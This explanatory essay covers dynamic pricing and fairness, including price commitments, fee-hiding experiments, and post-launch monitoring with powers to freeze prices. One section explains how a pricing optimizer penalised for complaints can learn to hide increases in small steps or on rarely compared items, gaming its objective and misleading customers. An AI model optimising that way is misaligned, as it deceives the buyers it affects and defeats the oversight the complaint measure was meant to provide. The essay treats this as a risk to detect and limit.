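Outsiders can't see those internal tests, and a later chief executive could withdraw the promise. In *Walmart CEO addresses dynamic pricing concerns*, James (2026) reports that some critics think a Walmart patent could still allow dynamic pricing. The commitments Dina lists don't rule out charging more at one store than at another, which is what got McDonald's into trouble. Nobody seems to have measured whether the letter reassured shoppers.

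A seller who makes a promise also gives up the chance to charge more when demand is high. In Nakamura and Steinsson's theory, however, a firm earns more by committing to steady prices. The firm keeps its word because breaking it would change what customers expect to pay in the future. This works only if customers can tell when the firm has broken its word, so a promise never to charge more because it is hot is much stronger than a promise never to be unfair.

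### Systems that learn to hide price increases

A company that wants to avoid offending customers might penalize its pricing optimizer for every complaint. The number of complaints is roughly

customers × share who notice × share of those who object × share of objectors who complain.

Suppose 10,000 customers face a 60-cent increase, 80 percent notice it, 75 percent of those object, and 4 percent of the objectors complain. The company gets 240 complaints. If the optimizer instead raises the price by 10 cents six times and only 20 percent of customers notice, the company gets 60. Customers end up paying the same price, and just as many would object if they knew, but an optimizer penalized for complaints learns to take small steps. It could also learn to raise the prices of products that people rarely compare. Neither result has to be intended, because the penalty favors anything that reduces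 complaints.

Judging price tests by revenue can also lead a company to hide fees. Deceptive Patterns, a website about misleading design, summarizes a field experiment on the ticket site StubHub with several million participants. People who did not see the fees at the start spent about 21 percent more and were 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase than those who did.

Hiding what others pay can also weaken buyers' objections to unequal prices. Allender, Liaukonyte and colleagues found this in *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation* (2021), which combined a theoretical model with an experiment that varied how easily buyers could learn what others paid. When buyers could see each other's prices, those facing a higher price wanted compensation, so the seller had to charge them less. Hiding the prices reduced this concern and let sellers charge more. In the model, hiding prices can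 be profitable even when buyers know the seller is doing it and adjust their expectations. An earlier account of the project, *Strategic Obfuscation and Price Fairness* (2018), reports that buyers who knew about the concealment were no less likely to buy.

However, buyers who could not see what others paid focused more on how much the seller was making. A seller that hides its prices therefore replaces complaints that someone else paid less with complaints that it makes too much money. Laboratory buyers also can't expose a seller by posting screenshots, and exposure ended Instacart's tests.

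Competition may not solve the problem. In the market experiments in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, sellers who could offer complicated products with useful add-ons made the unattractive features hard to see and kept prices above cost. When the researchers removed this option, prices quickly fell to cost.

A pricing team can keep its optimizer from hiding price increases by not letting it control how labels look, when fees appear or how many steps an increase takes. The team should also measure objections among people who know the facts, by showing a random sample of customers the price history and asking whether it is fair. It can separately ask customers what they think the price was last month. If complaints fall while fewer customers answer correctly, the optimizer has probably become better at hiding increases.

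### Signals to watch after launch

Once the price change is live everywhere, there is no control group left unless the company deliberately keeps some towns on the old policy. It is worth doing so for a year, while watching:

- repeat purchases by earlier customers, including purchases of other products
- complaints about prices, alongside the share of customers who noticed the change
- the share of customers who call the change unfair after seeing the price history
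- price increases that appear only when the software sees high demand
- different prices for the same item in neighboring shops or on different phones
- emergencies, a competitor's closure and news stories about the company's prices.

Someone must have the power to act on these signals at once. A shop manager should be able to freeze prices in that shop. One named person on duty, whose pay does not depend on pricing profits, should be able to freeze them everywhere without asking the pricing team. The software should automatically freeze increases when officials declare an emergency or its cost data stop arriving.

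Freezing means charging the last price that a reviewer or a documented cost justified. Restarting should require a second person and a written reason. A mistaken freeze is usually cheap. It would cost $36 for the shop whose optimizer recommended $2.60 for a $2.00 bottle of water on a hot day.
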